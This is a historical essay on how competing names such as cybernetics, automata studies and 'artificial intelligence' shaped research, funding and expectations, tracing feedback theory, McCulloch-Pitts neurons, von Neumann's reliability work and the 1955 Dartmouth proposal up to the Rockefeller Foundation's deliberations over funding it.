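# How competing names for thinking machines shaped AI research, from cybernetics to the present

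## What a name can do to a field of research

Since the 1940s scientists and engineers have tried to build machines that do the work of minds, and they have called this effort by several names. Norbert Wiener called his work cybernetics and centred it on feedback, the use of a system's own results to correct its behaviour. Mathematicians who studied abstract machines used the name automata studies. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, whose programs solved problems by manipulating symbols, preferred "complex information processing". "Artificial intelligence", the name that now covers nearly all of this work, dates from 1955.

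In the summer of 1955 John McCarthy, a young mathematician at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, were editing *Automata Studies*, a book of papers on abstract machines that came out in 1956. At the end of August they joined Marvin Minsky of Harvard and Nathaniel Rochester of IBM in drawing up a request to the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500, so that ten men could spend two months at Dartmouth working on "artificial intelligence". The new subject looked much like the subject of the book. McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955), in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, list the book among the editors' qualifications, and one of Shannon's two proposed topics was an approach to "automata". McCarthy (1987), in *The Dartmouth Conference*, recalled that Shannon had wanted a modest title for the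 book and that he himself wanted a bold one for the summer project.

Did choices like this change what researchers studied, who funded them and what they promised in return, or would the field have had much the same people, programs and money under any name?

### Two kinds of machine, two ways to make one think

An analogue device solves a problem by acting as a physical model of it. A quantity in the machine, such as a voltage or the turning of a shaft, varies smoothly in the same way as the quantity under study, and the operator reads off the result. The differential analyser that Vannevar Bush built at MIT worked like this. It weighed 100 tons, ran on 150 motors and, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center, needed no program.

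A digital computer represents everything as discrete digits and follows instructions stored in its memory, so it can do a new job when given new instructions. This flexibility was useful to the US Navy, which needed a different special-purpose computer to simulate each new aircraft design. In 1944 the Navy began a project to build a flight simulator that could imitate any design. Jay Forrester, who led the computer work at MIT, soon realized that analogue machines would be too slow. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) recounts that by early 1946 he had switched to a general-purpose digital machine, Whirlwind.

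How to make such a machine think is a separate question. In the symbolic approach, a programmer picks symbols to stand for things and writes explicit rules for manipulating them. The standard early example is Newell and Simon's Logic Theorist, which proved theorems in formal logic. In *Conjoined Twins* (2023), an account of early AI and computer science, the historian Thomas Haigh describes how the program treated reasoning as a tree. Each branch was a sequence of permitted operations on the formulas, each new step opened further branches, and the tree soon grew too big to explore in full. So the program used heuristics, or fallible rules of thumb, to drop the branches that looked unpromising.

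A neural network consists of simple connected units rather than such a list of rules. Each unit multiplies every incoming signal by the strength of the connection that carries it, adds up the results, and switches on if the total passes a threshold. For example, a unit might have two inputs, each either 0 or 1, with connection strengths of 1 and a threshold of 1.5. It switches on only when both inputs are on, so it computes "and". If both strengths are raised to 2, either input alone is enough, so the unit computes "or" without anyone rewriting a rule. Training uses examples to adjust the connection strengths across many units until the network's answers are correct.

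These distinctions match only loosely, though people at the time sometimes paired digital with symbolic and analogue with neural. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts had argued that real neurons behave as binary switches, which made the brain itself look digital, and John von Neumann borrowed the word "neurons" for the logic elements in his 1945 design for a computer. Rochester simulated nets of neurons on IBM's digital machines. Yet Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, described the dispute as one between symbolic and "continuous" systems, and said it split AI from cybernetics. There is no such split in the 1955 proposal, where McCarthy and colleagues listed neuron nets among their seven topics, next to programming computers to use language.

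### Four ways a name could matter

That list makes the later history of neural networks a good example of how a name can limit who and what belongs in a field. During the 1960s, Haigh writes, the leaders of AI drew firm lines to exclude some of the topics and approaches that had come down from cybernetics and automata studies. Such lines affect what textbooks cover and whom departments hire. They also give the people inside them a group to belong to. The preface to the *Daedalus* issue *Artificial Intelligence*, in a passage mostly about the trouble the name had caused, credits the term with helping to create a self-conscious community of researchers.

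A field's name also helps funders understand what they are paying for, which matters most when they cannot judge the technical work themselves. McCarthy recalled that when he and Minsky told Jerome Wiesner of MIT in 1958 that they wanted to start an artificial intelligence laboratory, Wiesner was enthusiastic. McCarthy thought the Dartmouth summer had helped, in part by naming the subject. It may have, but Wiesner might have agreed whatever they called it, because his military-funded laboratory had already undertaken to support six mathematics students. According to the National Research Council's chapter on artificial intelligence, he gave McCarthy and Minsky a room, two programmers, a secretary and a keypunch machine in exchange for supervising some of those students.

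A name can also set the standard by which a program is judged. If the makers of a program call it an "expert system", its buyers will compare it with an expert. These programs applied rules taken from human specialists to narrow tasks, and some of them did it well, but the National Research Council counts the term among their biggest problems because it implied a certain level of ability. Some users switched to "knowledge-based systems", which described the technology rather than the goal. "Complex information processing" was safe in the same way, since almost any computer program processes information.

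Finally, a name can colour how people read a result. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised researchers who gave parts of their programs names like UNDERSTAND or GOAL. He wrote that such a researcher is "merely begging the question" and may mislead himself most of all, in a passage that *wishful mnemonics* (2023) takes from a paper by Melanie Mitchell. McDermott suggested calling the program's main loop G0034 and seeing whether anybody still believed that it did what the old name claimed. According to Dr. Dobb's, his paper appeared in the newsletter of the AI group of the Association for Computing Machinery, so the complaint came from inside the field. He was warning about labels within programs and did not measure their effect. Whether the name "artificial intelligence" misleads people about the whole field is a separate question. Some critics thought it did, and the *Daedalus*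 preface says they resented the assumptions about knowledge that the name carried.

These effects can conflict. An ambitious name may help researchers win a grant, but it may also raise the standard they then have to meet.

### The rival explanation, and who paid

The account so far may overstate the influence of names. On the rival explanation, computers, techniques, people and military money shaped the field, and the names followed. Newell puts this most bluntly in a footnote, saying one can make a case that serious AI began as soon as computers had 4K of random-access memory, room for about four thousand words of data or instructions. If so, the name had little to do with when the field began.

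The order of events gives the idea some support. According to Haigh, Simon was telling students about the "thinking machine" he and Newell had invented about six months before the two arrived at Dartmouth. McCarthy remembered only two groups there with results from actual programs: Newell and Simon, with their colleague J. C. Shaw, and Arthur Samuel of IBM, whose program learned to play checkers. McCarthy said that he and Minsky "had theories". Newell and Simon, who had the strongest results, kept calling their work complex information processing for some years afterwards.

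The other half of the rival explanation is money, and its strength depends on how American research was funded in the 1950s. Private foundations backed small and speculative projects. Rockefeller supported Wiener's work on feedback in the 1940s, and later gave $7,500 of the $13,500 requested for the Dartmouth summer project. The Macy Foundation sponsored the conferences at which cybernetics took shape. Companies such as Bell Laboratories and IBM paid their own researchers, but federal contracts supported more than half of IBM's research and development in the 1950s, according to the National Research Council.

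The government, mostly through the armed services, paid for roughly three-quarters of the computer field before 1960. By 1950 it was spending $15 million to $20 million a year on computing. The Navy worked through the Office of Naval Research, founded in 1946 to keep wartime science going in peacetime. In 1949 Whirlwind alone took up nearly 65 per cent of the office's budget for mathematics research. The Air Force paid for almost all of the work on the Logic Theorist through the RAND Corporation, a think tank that began as a study of intercontinental warfare.

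ARPA, the defence research agency that the United States set up in response to the Soviet satellite Sputnik, began funding AI later and on a much larger scale. Its Information Processing Techniques Office opened in 1962, and from then until the 1990s the agency provided most of the country's support for AI research. The National Research Council reports that Project MAC at MIT, which developed ways for many people to share one computer, spent about a third of its $2.3 million annual budget on AI. That is more than $750,000 a year for one university, or about a hundred times the Dartmouth grant.

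The Air Force paid for the Logic Theorist under one name, and Rockefeller paid for cybernetics and for artificial intelligence within about a decade of each other. Neither funder seems to have needed a particular name. ARPA fits the rival explanation less well. J. C. R. Licklider, the first head of its computing office, argued that AI was central to the agency's mission because advanced military command and control systems would depend on it, and he used the term broadly. Once a large funder has a category like that, researchers may benefit a good deal from being inside it, and then what the name covers matters even if the money came first.

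### What evidence could tell them apart

The effect of a name is hard to isolate, mainly because machines, people, money and names all changed over the same years. An ideal test would change only the name. No historical case does this exactly, but some come close.

Documents from the time are better evidence than later memories for why somebody chose a name or what a funder thought it was paying for. McCarthy wrote his 1987 account without looking anything up, and said so. It puts the request to Rockefeller at $15,000, but the proposal's own budget comes to $13,500. The error is small, but the memoir is also a main source for the motives behind the names, and by 1987 McCarthy was on the winning side. He ends by remarking that the organisations that held out longest against "artificial intelligence" did not contribute much to the subject. Newell at least warns readers that he is a partisan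 in parts of the story. Seymour Papert, who wrote a well-known critique of neural networks with Minsky, likewise admits in *One AI or Many?* that he is not a neutral observer of their history.

Notes made at the time can correct such accounts. Some histories say that Shannon never came to the Dartmouth summer. Solomonoff's *Ray Solomonoff and the Dartmouth Summer Research Project in Artificial Intelligence, 1956* shows that he did, using the notebooks of a participant who stayed for the full eight weeks. *Cybernetics, Automata Studies, and the Dartmouth Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (Kline, 2011) also draws on unpublished archives. Documents need care too. Grant applicants write what they hope a funder will like, so a proposal is good evidence of how they sold a field but weaker evidence of what anyone meant to do all summer.

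Cases where one technique carried different names provide another kind of evidence. Edsger Dijkstra's algorithm finds the shortest route through a network by always extending the path that is shortest so far. A*, which a team at the Stanford Research Institute published in 1968 to plan routes for a robot, also uses an estimate of the distance still to go. It extends the path with the smallest *g* + *h*, where *g* is the path's length so far and *h* is the estimate. If *h* is zero, A* is the same as Dijkstra's algorithm. Haigh, who regards AI as a brand, points out that the makers of A* became prominent figures in AI while Dijkstra's work had no connection with it. This shows that the mathematics did not determine what counted as AI, but the comparison doesn't establish that the name had any further effect, since the two algorithms also came from different people with different purposes. A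 better comparison would be a case in which the people and the program stayed the same and only the label changed, which is roughly what happened when users of expert systems began to call them knowledge-based systems.

The reverse case, in which one name covers different techniques, may be the most telling. In the 1970s "artificial intelligence" meant mostly symbolic programs. Today, Haigh writes, it refers almost exclusively to neural networks that train themselves on large collections of data. The name had effects of its own if one technique lost funding because another with the same name had failed, or if people expected one technique to fulfill promises made for the other because they shared a name. But if each technique gained and lost support because of its own results, whatever people called it, the rival explanation is better.

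## Cybernetics and automata studies before 1955

Early in 1945, while John von Neumann was writing his design for a computer, he was talking with a group that wanted to found a "Teleological Society". Teleology is the study of purposes, and the group wanted to explore the idea that organisms and machines are basically the same kind of thing. According to Haigh, the society never formed, and its supporters relaunched the effort as cybernetics.

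In *Cybernetics*, the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener (1948) dates the word to the summer of 1947. He and the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth had found mathematicians, statisticians, electrical engineers and neurophysiologists working on the same problems in different vocabularies, and sometimes doing the same work three or four times over. They thought every existing term was too closely tied to one of these groups, so they made a new one from the Greek for "steersman". It was partly a tribute to James Clerk Maxwell's 1868 paper on governors, the devices that keep an engine running at a steady speed, because "governor" goes back to the same Greek word.

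The work had been going on for about five years before anyone coined the word "cybernetics". The Macy and Rockefeller foundations were already supporting it in 1946, before the word existed, so the name can't have attracted this money.

### Feedback, from a thermostat to a cat

Wiener became interested in feedback through his work on gunnery. During the Second World War, he and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to predict where an aircraft would be when a shell reached it. A pilot under fire will swerve, but the plane's speed and the pilot's training limit how he can do it. Their predictor turned out not to be worth building for anti-aircraft guns. But to work on the problem, they had to treat the pilot and the gunner as parts of a control system, and they came to think that people control their own movements by feedback.

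A thermostat is a simple example of negative feedback. Suppose someone sets it to 20 degrees and the room is at 17. The thermostat turns the heating on, then turns it off when the reading reaches 20. If someone then opens a window and the reading falls, the heating comes back on. The thermostat responds only to the difference between the reading and the setting, so it needs no information about windows or weather. The feedback is negative because the correction always works against the error.

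Negative feedback can also make errors grow if each correction is too large. A controller that both heats and cools might change the temperature at each step by some multiple of the last error. If the multiple is 0.5, a room that starts 4 degrees too cold is next 2 degrees too cold, then 1, then 0.5. If the multiple is 2.5, the controller adds 10 degrees and leaves the room 6 degrees too warm. It then takes away 15, which leaves the room 9 degrees too cold, and the swings keep growing. Engineers called this "hunting", and Wiener described how it could make a ship's steering gear break down completely.

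Wiener and Bigelow asked Rosenblueth whether any illness made patients overshoot when they tried to pick up a pencil. Rosenblueth immediately named purpose tremor, which often goes with injury to the cerebellum. The three published their view of purposeful behaviour in 1943.

One matching symptom is suggestive at best, but Wiener and Rosenblueth later tried a quantitative test. They loaded a cat's thigh muscle until a tap made it contract repeatedly. Using the methods engineers applied to hunting, they calculated a rate of about 13.9 contractions per second. The measured rates ranged from 7 to 30, mostly between 12 and 17. Wiener called the agreement excellent, which seems generous given that range, though he also said that he and Rosenblueth were still repeating the work and that it might yet fail.

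In a Japanese article on how Wiener's conception of cybernetics changed, Sugimoto finds that Wiener stressed negative feedback in 1943, turned to control mechanisms in 1944 after working with von Neumann, and proposed communication as the common subject in 1945. The subtitle of Wiener's 1948 book includes both control and communication.

### Why brains and computers looked alike

The digital side of the comparison came from Warren McCulloch, who studied the organisation of the brain, and Walter Pitts, a young logician. In 1943 they published a model of a neuron that is much simpler than a living cell. The model neuron is either on or off, and some of its inputs excite it while others inhibit it. *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (von Neumann, 1952) mostly uses a version that subtracts the number of active inhibiting inputs from the number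 of active exciting ones. If the result reaches the neuron's threshold, the neuron fires one time step later.

With two exciting inputs, such a neuron computes "and" if its threshold is 2 and "or" if its threshold is 1. With one exciting input, one inhibiting input and a threshold of 1, it fires only when the exciting input is active and the inhibiting input is not.

Four of these neurons can add two binary digits. An "and" neuron produces the carry. Two others detect "the first but not the second" and "the second but not the first", and an "or" neuron combines their outputs to produce the units digit. For 1 + 1, the carry neuron fires and the units neuron doesn't, which gives 10, or two in binary.

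A calculation gives the same result whether the parts that carry it out are nerve cells, relays or vacuum tubes. Von Neumann said he could just as well have called his "neuron" an electrical relay. When Pitts came to MIT in 1943, Wiener showed him vacuum tubes and told him they were the ideal way to build his nets in metal. Anyone who accepted the model had a good reason to think of the brain as a kind of digital computer. Unlike the neural networks that later researchers trained, these nets had fixed thresholds and connections, and they learned only if somebody designed a learning circuit into them.

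The claim that real neurons are only switches was the weak point. Haigh reports that von Neumann, in lectures left unfinished at his death, held that living neurons mix digital and analogue mechanisms. Claude Shannon, in his 1953 review *Computers and Automata*, thought people had perhaps been over-enthusiastic in comparing brains with computers, and found the differences more useful than the likenesses. The brain had about a million times as many elements as the largest computer. Its local wiring looked random, whereas a single wrong connection could stop a computer from working. Shannon was also unsure whether the single neuron was the right level for analysing the brain.

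### What the Macy conferences argued about

People from all these fields met at the Macy conferences in New York, which ran from 1946 to 1953 with McCulloch as chair. About twenty people attended each two-day meeting, where they presented informal papers, argued and ate together. According to Haigh, they argued most about how closely brains resemble computers and whether a machine could learn from its surroundings.

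Perception was another topic. Wiener wanted to know how people recognise a square whatever its size or position. McCulloch met the same problem while designing a device to let blind people read print by ear, since it had to produce the same pattern of sound for large and small letters. His design scanned each letter at a series of magnifications. When the neuroanatomist Gerhardt von Bonin saw the diagram, he asked whether it showed the fourth layer of the visual cortex. McCulloch and Pitts then developed a theory of vision from the resemblance and presented it at the conference in the spring of 1947. The step from a wiring diagram to the brain now seems rather quick, but the meetings were meant to encourage such steps.

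The members disagreed about how widely to apply their ideas, and Wiener, who coined the name "cybernetics", wanted a narrower field than some others who used it. The anthropologists Gregory Bateson and Margaret Mead urged him to give much of his energy to the problems of society. He declined because his methods needed long runs of statistics under nearly constant conditions. He saw no point, for example, in combining steel industry figures from before and after the Bessemer process.

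The conferences also changed their name. *A Short History of Cybernetics in the United States* (Umpleby, 2008) gives the original title as "Circular Causal and Feedback Mechanisms in Biological and Social Systems". After Wiener's book appeared, Heinz von Foerster, who edited the proceedings, suggested putting "Cybernetics" in front. The sponsor and the chairman stayed the same, so this is close to a case where only the label changed. But the new name's effect is hard to judge, because written proceedings exist only for the last five meetings, which began at about the time of the change.

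The word "cybernetics" spread fast outside the conferences. American Heritage's *1948 Fifty Years Ago* (2025) describes intellectuals avidly discussing Wiener's book at the end of 1948 while struggling with its mathematics, which begins abruptly around page 60.

### "Giant Brains" and Turing's test

Edmund Berkeley, a former insurance executive, wrote for a much wider audience. In *Giant Brains; or, Machines That Think* (1949), he argued that the new machines could already think. Since nobody could watch a brain closely enough to see what thinking is, he defined it by behaviour. He counted adding 12 and 8, reading a signpost to pick a road, and looking up a house on a map as thinking. He reasoned that existing machines qualified because they could add, choose between procedures by comparing a number with 3, and store information and find it again.

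The argument depends on the step from "people think when they do this" to "anything that does this is thinking". If that step is sound, an ordinary desk adding machine thinks, and Berkeley did use one as an example. He set a higher standard for a "mechanical brain", which had to handle information, pass it automatically from one part of the machine to another, and have flexible control over the order of its operations. Every digital computer met that standard, and so did at least one analogue machine, a differential analyser that MIT finished in 1942 and that Berkeley put first on his list of mechanical brains.

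He acknowledged that no machine yet built could make bright guesses, work out all its own instructions, or perceive and interpret a complex situation, all of which a fox could do. He expected machines to do most of these things eventually. According to Haigh, he also forecast machine translation, speech recognition and automated psychological therapy. Herbert Simon first learned about computers from the book, and later built a small logic kit that its makers sold by mail order as a "genuine brain machine".

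Alan Turing, the British mathematician who had worked out the theory of computing machines in 1936, set a much harder test in his 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence". He replaced the question "can machines think?" with a game in which a questioner exchanges written messages with an unseen person and an unseen machine, and tries to work out which is which. Fast arithmetic doesn't help the machine, and may give it away. In one of Turing's sample conversations, the questioner asks a machine why a line of its sonnet compares somebody to a summer's day rather than a winter's day. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average questioner would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of guessing right after five minutes.

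*The New Machine*, a history of this period, describes Turing as bolder in a 1948 report than in his article for a philosophy journal, where he had to justify every sentence. The report openly discussed machines that would organise themselves, learn and show initiative.

Berkeley and Turing could have agreed about nearly everything the computers of 1950 did, but they disagreed about what counted as thinking, and therefore about what work remained. By Berkeley's definition, engineers had already built thinking machines and now had to improve them. No machine was close to passing Turing's test, and most of the work needed to pass it was programming.

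### What was in "Automata Studies"

Von Neumann avoided calling computers brains, and his own word was "automata". In September 1948 he spoke at a symposium on the brain and behaviour. In the published version of the talk, *The General and Logical Theory of Automata*, he told the audience that he was an outsider to most of their fields and could offer only "the mathematical approach". He later defined an automaton as a box with a fixed number of inputs and outputs, each either on or off, and a rule for which outputs follow which inputs after a delay. A mathematician can then ask what such boxes can compute, how few kinds of part they need, and what happens when the parts fail.

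The volume that Shannon and John McCarthy edited has thirteen papers, according to the Swedish bookseller Akademibokhandeln's contents list. Von Neumann's paper is about failure, and he first gave it as lectures at Caltech in January 1952. McCulloch recalls in *The Stability of Biological Systems* that von Neumann used to put the problem in everyday terms, asking how he could drink three glasses of whiskey, enough to change the thresholds of his neurons, and still think, speak and walk.

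One of von Neumann's methods for getting reliable results from unreliable parts was to take a vote. If three copies of a part each fail 10 per cent of the time, independently, and a perfect voter accepts the majority answer, the result is wrong only when at least two copies fail. The chance that exactly two fail is 3 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.027, and the chance that all three fail is 0.001, so the vote is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time. For a failure rate *p*, the probability of a wrong vote is 3*p*² − 2*p*³.

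Real voters are also parts that can fail. If the voter gives the wrong answer 10 per cent of the time, the final result is wrong about 12.2 per cent of the time, which is worse than using one part with no vote. Adding further votes on the votes raises the same problem again, and Shannon (1958), in *Von Neumann's Contributions to Automata Theory*, compared it to asking who will watch the watchman. Von Neumann found a threshold at a voter failure rate of one in six. At or above it, repeated voting drives the error rate towards 50 per cent. Below it, the error rate settles somewhat above the voter's own failure rate.

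This method needs a huge number of parts for a machine of any depth, so von Neumann also tried replacing each wire with a bundle and reading the bundle as "on" when nearly all its wires were on. In Shannon's example, a machine as complex and fast as a brain, built from parts that fail once in 200 uses, could run for a hundred years with about one error if it used 60,000 times as many parts. McCulloch says in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was still unhappy because the result required better neurons than he could expect in real brains.

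The same paper contains a network that learns. After signal *b* has followed signal *a* 256 times, the network anticipates *b* whenever *a* arrives. Von Neumann called this learning "in the crudest and most inefficient way".

Several of the other papers were about what simple machines can do in principle. Stephen Kleene, a logician, worked out exactly which patterns of past signals a net of McCulloch-Pitts neurons can recognise. For example, such a net can detect whether a signal has come an even number of times. It can't determine whether a run of one signal is as long as the run of another that follows it if the runs can be any length, because the count could outgrow any fixed memory. Moore (1956), in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines*, asked how much an experimenter can learn about a sealed machine's internal states by feeding in signals and watching what comes out. Marvin Minsky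 studied which simple elements are enough to build every finite automaton. Shannon's paper was about Turing machines, idealised computers that read and write symbols on an endless tape. He showed that a Turing machine with only two internal states can imitate all the others if it has enough symbols.

W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist, and McCarthy addressed intelligence more directly. Ashby wanted to build an "intelligence-amplifier", a machine that would produce many possible answers and select among them, and so choose better than its designer. McCarthy called a problem well defined if there is a test for a proposed answer. He treated solving the problem as running the test in reverse, starting from the result "correct" and finding an answer that produces it. In principle a machine could try every candidate, but for most problems that would take far too long.

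### The modest title

McCarthy recalled in *The Dartmouth Conference* that Shannon did not want the book to seem arrogant and ruled out any phrase that suggested machine intelligence. Documents from the time partly support this by showing that he liked the word "automata". The 1955 Dartmouth proposal describes the forthcoming book as a study on "The Theory of Automata", and Shannon had already used the word in the title of his 1953 review. The evidence for his reason, however, is McCarthy's recollection. Any such rule applied only to the book's title, since Ashby's paper has "intelligence" in its own.

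McCarthy also wrote that many of the papers seemed "pedestrian" to him, but didn't say which ones or why. This may be because most of the papers in the book proved results about idealised machines, and few explained how to make a real one behave intelligently. But his own paper was also about Turing machines, and he admitted that he had not thought much about using computers until a summer job at IBM in 1955 converted him to the idea. His interests may have changed while the book was in preparation. A bolder title might have drawn bolder papers, but McCarthy was still working on theory himself when he and his co-editor asked for contributions. His disappointment and his wish to keep clear of cybernetics affected his choice of a name for the Dartmouth project.

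### Where programming fitted

Neither "cybernetics" nor "automata studies" excluded the programming of digital computers. In 1940 Wiener sent Vannevar Bush a memorandum recommending an electronic binary machine that would carry out a sequence of operations without human help. In the preface to the 1961 second edition of *Cybernetics*, he counted Arthur Samuel's checkers program among the learning machines that cybernetics had studied from the start. McCarthy remembered the same program as one of the few real results at Dartmouth.

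Still, programming was never central to cybernetics. The eight chapters of the 1948 edition of Wiener's *Cybernetics* cover subjects such as time series, feedback and the nervous system, and none has programming in its title. Wiener typically succeeded by matching a control circuit to a piece of physiology, as with the cat, and for this he needed mathematics and a laboratory more than a computer.

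Automata studies had a looser boundary, and Shannon drew it in different places at different times. In 1953 he was most excited by what computers might do besides arithmetic, such as translating languages and playing games, and he discussed programmed machines and automata together. In 1958 he left out von Neumann's flow diagrams and programming methods to keep to "the automata area proper".

The names probably explain only part of the neglect, because the programmers were also stuck. The article printed just before Shannon's in 1953 describes a program that seemed to learn. It printed figures, and when the operator approved of one, that figure became more likely to appear again. But the operator could teach the machine only what the programmer had foreseen. The article said that a program able to learn anything an operator chose to teach it would need "some entirely new ideas", and that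 progress seemed to be held up for the present.

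## How the name "artificial intelligence" was chosen and funded, 1955 and 1956

The Dartmouth proposal of 31 August 1955 begins its list of problems with programming, which had seemed to be holding up progress two years earlier. McCarthy and colleagues wrote that computers might be too slow and have too little memory to simulate the higher functions of the brain, but that the main obstacle was people's inability to write programs that took full advantage of the machines they already had. They thought a carefully selected group could make a significant advance on at least one of the listed problems in a summer.

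### The conjecture and the seven topics

The project rested on the conjecture that people can in principle describe every feature of intelligence, including learning, precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

Von Neumann had already made part of this conjecture at the 1948 symposium on the brain, where he said that a suitable net of McCulloch-Pitts neurons can do anything that somebody can describe completely and unambiguously in words. But he doubted that a usable description always exists. For some abilities, such as seeing that two shapes are alike, he thought the simplest description might be the brain's wiring diagram. The conjecture assumes that a usable description always does exist. If it is right, researchers can program the features of intelligence one at a time without first working out how the brain is wired.

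McCarthy attended that symposium as a new graduate student. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), he said it gave him the idea of making computers behave intelligently, although he found no hint of the idea in the proceedings when he looked them up many years later.

Five of the seven topics in the proposal could have been described under an older name. Neuron nets, the third topic, belonged to both cybernetics and automata studies, and the proposal credits more earlier researchers under that heading than under all the others together. The fourth, the "size of a calculation", came directly from McCarthy's and Shannon's work on automata. The proposers wanted a theory of how much calculation a problem requires, because trying every possible answer can quickly become impractical. A four-digit lock has 10,000 combinations, for example, and each extra digit multiplies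 that number by ten. Self-improvement resembled the work on learning machines in cybernetics, and forming abstractions from sensory data resembled the problem, discussed at the Macy conferences, of how people recognise a square. The seventh topic was the idea that creative thinking is orderly thinking with some guided randomness added, and Ashby's "intelligence-amplifier" worked on a similar principle.

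The other two topics were programming and language, and they are the best argument for a new name. The proposers speculated that much of human thought consists of manipulating words by rules. On this view, people generalise by adding a new word, along with rules for what sentences containing it imply and what implies them. Somebody might add the word "pet", with one rule that a dog living with a family is a pet and another that somebody feeds a pet. A program with both rules could work out that somebody feeds the family's dog. The proposers admitted that nobody had formulated this idea very precisely or worked out any examples.

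### Four plans for one summer

Each proposer also wrote his own plan, and these plans had less in common than the title suggests. Shannon wanted to apply information theory to computers and models of the brain, and to develop such models alongside the environments they had to cope with, starting with simple ones. Minsky planned a machine that would learn how its actions changed what it sensed, and so build an internal model of its surroundings in which it could try things out before acting. Rochester asked how a program could show originality when a programmer normally has to give it a rule for every situation, and he hoped to achieve this with randomness.

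In the proposal he wrote with colleagues, McCarthy planned to study the relation of language to intelligence. He argued that applying trial and error directly to sensations and movements would never produce very complicated behaviour, and he proposed an artificial language in which a computer could make conjectures and refer to itself.

Shannon's and Minsky's plans would have suited a Macy conference. Minsky had built a machine to simulate learning by nerve nets and had written his doctoral thesis on them. The name "artificial intelligence" suited the group's aims but did not identify a shared method. McCarthy, who chose the name, had the plan furthest from the older fields.

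### McCarthy's reasons

McCarthy gave his two best-known reasons for the name more than thirty years later. The first was his disappointment with the papers for *Automata Studies*. He recalled in *The Dartmouth Conference* that when he named the summer project, he "wanted to nail the flag to the mast", or commit himself publicly to the goal of machine intelligence.

McCarthy had told much the same story to Pamela McCorduck, whose history *Machines Who Think* first appeared in 1979. *The Relentlessness and Multiple Lives of AI* (Artzi, 2025) reprints the passage. McCarthy gave way to Shannon over the book's title because he thought it wouldn't make much difference, and felt he had learned his lesson when the papers came in. By 2007 he was more forgiving, and told the Computer History Museum that he "really didn't have any right to complain" because the volume contained Stephen Kleene's famous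 paper.

The same interview suggests that McCarthy also had a technical reason for moving away from automata. As a student at Princeton, he told von Neumann about an idea for representing a brain and its environment as two finite automata, machines with a fixed set of internal states. Von Neumann urged him to write it up. McCarthy later decided it was a bad idea because the structure of a finite automaton was no way to represent knowledge. Someone who learns that a shop closes at five can use that fact to plan a trip, warn a friend or explain a locked door. In an automaton's table of states and transitions, the same fact would be spread across many entries, and adding it would mean changing them all.

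McCarthy gave his second reason about a year after the first, in a mostly hostile review of *The Question of Artificial Intelligence*, a book about the field. He wrote that one purpose of the new term was "to escape association with 'cybernetics'", whose concentration on analogue feedback seemed misguided to him. He also wanted to avoid having to either accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him.

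The proposal supports the technical part of this. It says that if a machine can do a job, somebody can program a digital computer to simulate that machine. Anyone who believes this can write programs and has little need to build special feedback circuits. In his review, McCarthy said the Dartmouth meeting was the first to emphasise this in public, and that Wiener, von Neumann, McCulloch and Ashby had not thought in those terms. He acknowledged that Turing had made the same point in print in 1950. But when he asked a panel of AI researchers in about 1979 whether they had read Turing's paper early in their work, none had.

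The part about Wiener is harder to check. The proposers were applying to a foundation that had funded Wiener's work, so they were unlikely to write that they wanted to get away from him. The guest list helps a little. In May 1956 McCarthy sent Rockefeller the names of eleven people who planned to attend. The list left out Wiener but included Julian Bigelow, who had built the wartime gunnery predictor with him, and Oliver Selfridge, who had links to his group. Ashby and McCulloch both came in July. Kline calls the relationships between cybernetics, automata studies and AI in this period complex, and the list supports that view. If McCarthy was avoiding anything, it was probably Wiener and the word "cybernetics", since he was happy to have cyberneticians attend.

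His memory conflicts with the proposal on one point. He wrote in the review that the term "artificial intelligence" showed that the group was not considering human behaviour, except as a clue to effective ways of doing tasks. That describes his later work well, but the proposal discusses the higher functions of the human brain, speculates about human thought and lists neuron nets as a topic. He seems to have read the neat separation from psychology and brain science into the name later.

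None of this makes McCarthy's two reasons false, and they are compatible. He found automata theory too narrow, and cybernetics was tied to the wrong machines and to an overbearing founder. Still, nearly all the evidence for his motives comes from McCarthy himself. In 2007 he gave a simpler account: "I had to call it something, so I called it 'Artificial Intelligence.'" Artzi looked for something interesting, "maybe even nefarious", in the term's origin and found only ordinary academic marketing.

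### Was the phrase new?

McCarthy was never sure that he had invented the term "artificial intelligence". He told McCorduck that he wouldn't swear he hadn't seen it before, and in 1987 he vaguely recalled having seen or heard it. Twenty years later he still hadn't found an earlier source.

According to *The history of "artificial intelligence"*, a 2023 post on the linguistics blog Language Log, the *Oxford English Dictionary*'s first citation for "artificial intelligence" is the proposal, which uses the phrase repeatedly with no quotation marks or other sign that it is new. Perhaps people were already saying it, or the proposers thought its meaning was obvious. The phrase had appeared earlier with other meanings. In a 1792 translation of Proclus, a simple geometrical problem needs no "artificial intelligence", apparently meaning expert understanding, and a 1907 book on the aristocracy uses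 the phrase eight times for some kind of unnatural trickery.

The best candidate for an earlier use of the phrase in nearly its modern sense comes from a reader's comment under the post. In 1951 the magazine *Startling Stories* printed a tale by E. Hamilton about a metal giant called Grag, who had "an artificial intelligence equal to the human". Nobody has shown that McCarthy read it, but it appeared four years before the proposal, so his doubt was reasonable. As far as anyone knows, McCarthy and his colleagues were the first to use the phrase as the name of a research project.

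### What Rockefeller thought it was paying for

In his review, McCarthy criticized historians for guessing at motives when they could read old proposals and the funders' memoranda. He wrote that anyone who wanted to know why the Rockefeller Foundation had given him $7,500 could start by asking whether someone there had written a memorandum about it, and someone at the foundation had written one.

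McCarthy first approached the foundation in February 1955. Warren Weaver, who directed its work in the natural sciences, referred him to Robert Morison, the director of biological and medical research. Weaver knew the field better than most officials, having written a book on information theory with Shannon in 1949. In a note to Morison on 14 June, quoted in *Animo nullius* (Penn, 2023), he was "very doubtful" that the foundation should do anything about McCarthy's request, but he left Morison free to decide. That month McCarthy and Shannon met Morison to discuss what sort of proposal might succeed, and Morison was unsure that there would be any money.

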